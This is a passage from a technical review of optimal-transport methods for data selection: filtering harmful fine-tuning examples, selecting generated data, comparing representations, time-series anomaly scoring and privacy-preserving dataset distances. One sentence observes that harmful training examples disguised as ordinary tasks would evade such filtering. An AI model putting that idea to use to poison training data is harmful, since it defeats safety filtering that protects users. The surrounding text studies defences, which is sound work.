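Moving away from the harmful set did not help by itself, perhaps because the exact transport distance is a convex function of the weights. Its maximum therefore lies at a corner, where a single example has all the weight. An algorithm that only maximises this distance shifts weight towards the example with the largest average distance from the harmful set, and the weights of the other examples mean little.

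Replacing the 50 task examples with safe examples from a general safety dataset made the model more harmful than fine-tuning on everything. Those safe examples probably cover the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, so moving the training data towards them also favours the harmful examples. The 50 task examples therefore seem to work mainly as a description of the task. The harmful examples stood out because they came from a separate collection of adversarial conversations. A harmful example written to look like an ordinary task would be much harder to find.

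Simple word statistics also separated the two sources quite well. For Qwen3 8B on the same data, the rate of harmful answers was 16.8% after DSIR selection and 16.6% after transport selection. But transport was better at preserving useful data. On a news classification task, Llama's accuracy was 85.9% after transport selection and 75.7% after DSIR.

The final fine-tuning step also weights the selected examples in proportion to exp(w). Since the weights w sum to 1 across 5,000 examples, a typical w is 0.0002, and exp(w) is almost 1 for nearly all of them. Selection without this weighting gave 20.5% harmful answers, so most of the benefit came from removing examples.

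### Training data written by another model

Li and colleagues select data for a model trained in rounds. In each round, a larger model writes new training examples, their method selects 20% or 50% of them, and the smaller model trains on everything selected so far. They found that over the rounds, the generated examples drift away from the task and increasingly repeat one another. The transport potential measures the drift but not the repetition, since two copies of an example always get the same potential.

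They therefore add a second term. All examples start with equal weights, and each step has three parts:

1. Compute the potential of every example for the current weights.
2. Compute the weighted mean similarity of every example to all the generated ones.
3. Standardise the two lists, add them, and multiply each weight by exp(−0.1 × the sum).

After 10 or 20 steps, the examples with the largest weights form the selection. An example loses weight if it is far from the task or if similar examples already have a lot of weight.

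Li and colleagues use transport because comparing each example with the average of the task examples would favour the largest group of tasks. However, their values of ε, 0.5 and 1, may bring that average back. Each example is a gradient of length one, and two unrelated gradients of this length have a squared distance close to 2. If most costs are near 2, these values of ε are large compared with the differences between costs. The potential then approaches the mean cost, which is 2 minus twice the mean similarity to the task examples. This mean and the second term are nearly the same quantities that make up the MMD score of Zhu and colleagues.

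They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model on ten question-answering benchmarks in three subject groups. Averaging their group results over both rounds and both selection sizes gives these changes in accuracy relative to the original model:

| Training examples | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All generated examples | 0.0 |
| Random selection | +0.5 |
| Gradient similarity | +0.4 |
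| TSDS (nearest neighbours with a penalty for crowding) | +0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | +1.5 |

The method came first in nine of the twelve group averages, and random selection came first in two. The advantage is fairly consistent but small. TSDS, which is also based on optimal transport, did no better than random selection.

### The distance or the representation

These methods differ in how they represent examples and how they select them, so a good result does not show which part helped. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They selected from about 198,000 instructions with answers, mainly to train Llama 2 7B, and used five target tasks with 8 to 81 examples each.

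They compared three representations: the gradients from LESS, the language model's internal vectors, and the output of a ready-made sentence encoder. For each one, they sorted the pool by distance to the task examples, cut it into ten groups, and trained a model on 500 examples from each group. With gradients, the loss on the task examples rose steadily with distance. With the other two representations, distance barely predicted loss, and the farthest group sometimes had the lowest loss.

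A low loss did not guarantee good performance on the task. On four of the five tasks, the group nearest by sentence encoder gave better test results than the group nearest by gradients, despite a much higher loss. When Nayak and colleagues selected 500 to 10,000 examples from the whole pool, selecting by gradients gave the best test results on three tasks.

They then tried other selection rules with the same gradients. With small budgets, the best rule cycled through the task examples, selecting the nearest remaining candidate to each in turn. With larger budgets, two rules derived from transport did somewhat better. Ranking the candidates by their highest similarity to any task example did poorly on three tasks, possibly because a few task examples accounted for most of the selected candidates. Random selection often matched or beat many of the methods as the budget grew.

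These rankings did not carry over to a newer pool, Dolci Instruct. No selection rule was consistently best there, and the two representations that take less compute often matched or beat gradients on three tasks. Gradient distance was still linked to loss. Some models, such as Qwen3 4B on a harder version of MMLU, did better without fine-tuning, a baseline that studies often leave out.

One of the two transport rules that did well makes little use of optimal transport. Nayak and colleagues move mass from the task examples to the pool and let the mass on the pool side deviate from equal shares, with a penalty weight of 0.0001 and an entropic regularisation strength ε of 0.01. In the Sinkhorn updates, this multiplies each pool potential by 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01), or about 1%, so these potentials are practically zero. Each task example then spreads its mass over the pool according to distance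 alone, and a candidate's total is a soft count of the task examples close to it. Mai and colleagues likewise found that setting the potentials to zero hardly changed the results for label errors. The evidence therefore suggests that the representation matters more than the transport step, at least when the task has only a few dozen examples.

Gradients take a lot of compute because every candidate needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, but a smaller model can provide them. When two models with 135 million parameters supplied the gradients, the selected data matched or beat randomly selected data on all five tasks, and on some tasks beat the data chosen with the 7-billion-parameter model's own gradients.

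Nayak and colleagues also prove that a model's test loss is at most the sum of several terms, including the Wasserstein distance from the selected examples to the task examples and the distance from the task examples to the test set. Selection can reduce only the first of these terms. With eight task examples, the second may be large. Another theorem bounds the advantage of the best subset over a random one, using a term that shrinks as B^(−1/d) for a budget of B examples in d dimensions. In their 8,192 dimensions, increasing the budget from 500 to 10,000 reduces this term by only 0.04%, so it cannot explain why random selection catches up in practice. The theorem also assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl, which language models do not have.

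### Sensor readings and other time series

A time series does not divide naturally into examples to score, so *TimeLAVA* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, 2026) cuts each series into overlapping windows. It compares windows by their wavelet coefficients, which describe how strongly the signal varies at each time scale and moment. The comparison therefore distinguishes a brief spike from a slow drift, and from the same spike at another point in the window.

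A machine may switch between normal states that the reference series covers in different proportions, and a sensor fault may lie far from every reference window. Liu and colleagues therefore use unbalanced transport, this time with flexible masses on both sides, and minimise

Σ C_ij P_ij + κ × KL(row sums | a) + κ × KL(column sums | b),

where KL is the version for masses that need not have equal totals, Σ (r log(r/a) − r + a). The price κ works like τ in the example with night photographs, and the problem approaches ordinary transport as κ grows.

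The dual problem has the same constraints as before, f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij, but a different objective:

maximise Σ a_i κ(1 − exp(−f_i/κ)) + Σ b_j κ(1 − exp(−g_j/κ)).

By the envelope theorem, the rate of change with the mass a_i is κ(1 − exp(−f_i/κ)) instead of f_i. Liu and colleagues put this quantity in place of the potential in the transport score. It can never exceed κ:

| Potential f | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
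|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change, κ = 1 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The new quantity always rises with f, so it ranks single windows in the same order as the potentials do. But Liu and colleagues average the scores of all windows that contain a given moment, and the new quantity keeps one extreme window from dominating that average.

Outliers also have a limited effect on the total distance. Suppose they make up a share ζ of the data and lie at a distance d from the reference. If the plan matches a fraction m of their mass, they add ζ × (m d + 2κ(m log m − m + 1)) to the total. This is lowest at m = exp(−d/2κ), where it equals 2ζκ(1 − exp(−d/2κ)), so they never add more than 2ζκ. If 1% of the data are outliers at a distance of 500 and κ = 1, they add at most 0.02, whereas they would add about 5 under ordinary transport.

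The same limit undermines their bound on a model's validation loss, which has the same three terms as that of Just and colleagues. Take one training example at 0 with the label 0, one validation example at 10 with the label 1, and a model that always outputs 0. The labels change slowly enough between these two points to make the disagreement term zero. With κ = 0.1, the unbalanced distance is at most 0.2, so for a Lipschitz constant of 1 the stated bound is also at most 0.2, but the true loss is 1. The bound fails because the unbalanced distance can ignore mass, so it cannot guarantee anything about the loss on that mass.

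The experiments are more encouraging. On four sets of monitoring data from servers and spacecraft, TimeLAVA was the best of nine methods at finding anomalies. On the server dataset SMD, it had a 0.91 probability of ranking an anomalous moment as worse than a normal one, compared with 0.87 for the next best method. It ran in 14 seconds. It relied on a clean reference series, which some of the other methods do not need.

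In another test, Liu and colleagues damaged 20% of the segments in a series of exchange rates with noise, spikes, drifts or changes of scale. The same probability was 0.78 for TimeLAVA and 0.54 for a method based on influence functions. On movement data with wrong labels, TimeLAVA did best when the errors came in periodic bursts, with an F1 of 0.78 at a 15% error rate, against 0.65 for the influence method. When the errors were random, it was about as good as nearest-neighbour Shapley values. Liu and colleagues caution that an incomplete reference series can make rare but important patterns look worthless.

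### Data that the owners will not share

Hospitals or companies may want to know how far apart their datasets are without showing them to each other. The triangle inequality lets them bound the distance between datasets a and b using any third dataset c, because the distances from a to c and from c to b add up to at least the distance from a to b. The sum equals that distance if c lies halfway along the optimal plan. For the training points 0, 1 and 5 and the validation points 0 and 2, the halfway dataset has masses of 1/3 at 0, 1/6 at 0.5, 1/6 at 1.5 and 1/3 at 3.5. It is 2/3 away from each dataset, which gives the full distance of 4/3.

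The parties can search for such a set together. They start from an arbitrary set c. Each party computes the set halfway between c and its own data and sends it to a coordinator, which replaces c with the set halfway between the two it receives. They then repeat these steps. By the triangle inequality, the sum of the distances from c to the two parties' data never increases. FedBary, a method from 2024, uses Wasserstein distances to value data in this kind of setting.

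This can still expose private data, even though the raw data stays with its owner. Suppose c and the private dataset have the same number of points, and the optimal plan pairs them one to one. Anyone who knows c and receives the halfway points m can work out the pairs and recover each private point as 2m − c. Sending a few averaged points instead of one per record reveals less but makes the distance less accurate.

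Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to a published number, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were different. The transport distance needs little noise because one record can change it only slightly. If no two points are more than Δ apart, replacing one of N records moves a mass of 1/N by at most Δ, so the distance changes by at most Δ/N. With 50,000 records and Δ = 1, noise of about 0.00002 is enough at a common privacy setting.

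Two parties can privately publish the distance between their datasets, but not a reliable list of which records are bad. Scores for individual records are much harder to protect. Replacing a record can change its own potential by as much as Δ, however large the dataset is, and no two potentials differ by more than Δ. Noise large enough to hide one record would therefore be as large as the differences between the scores.
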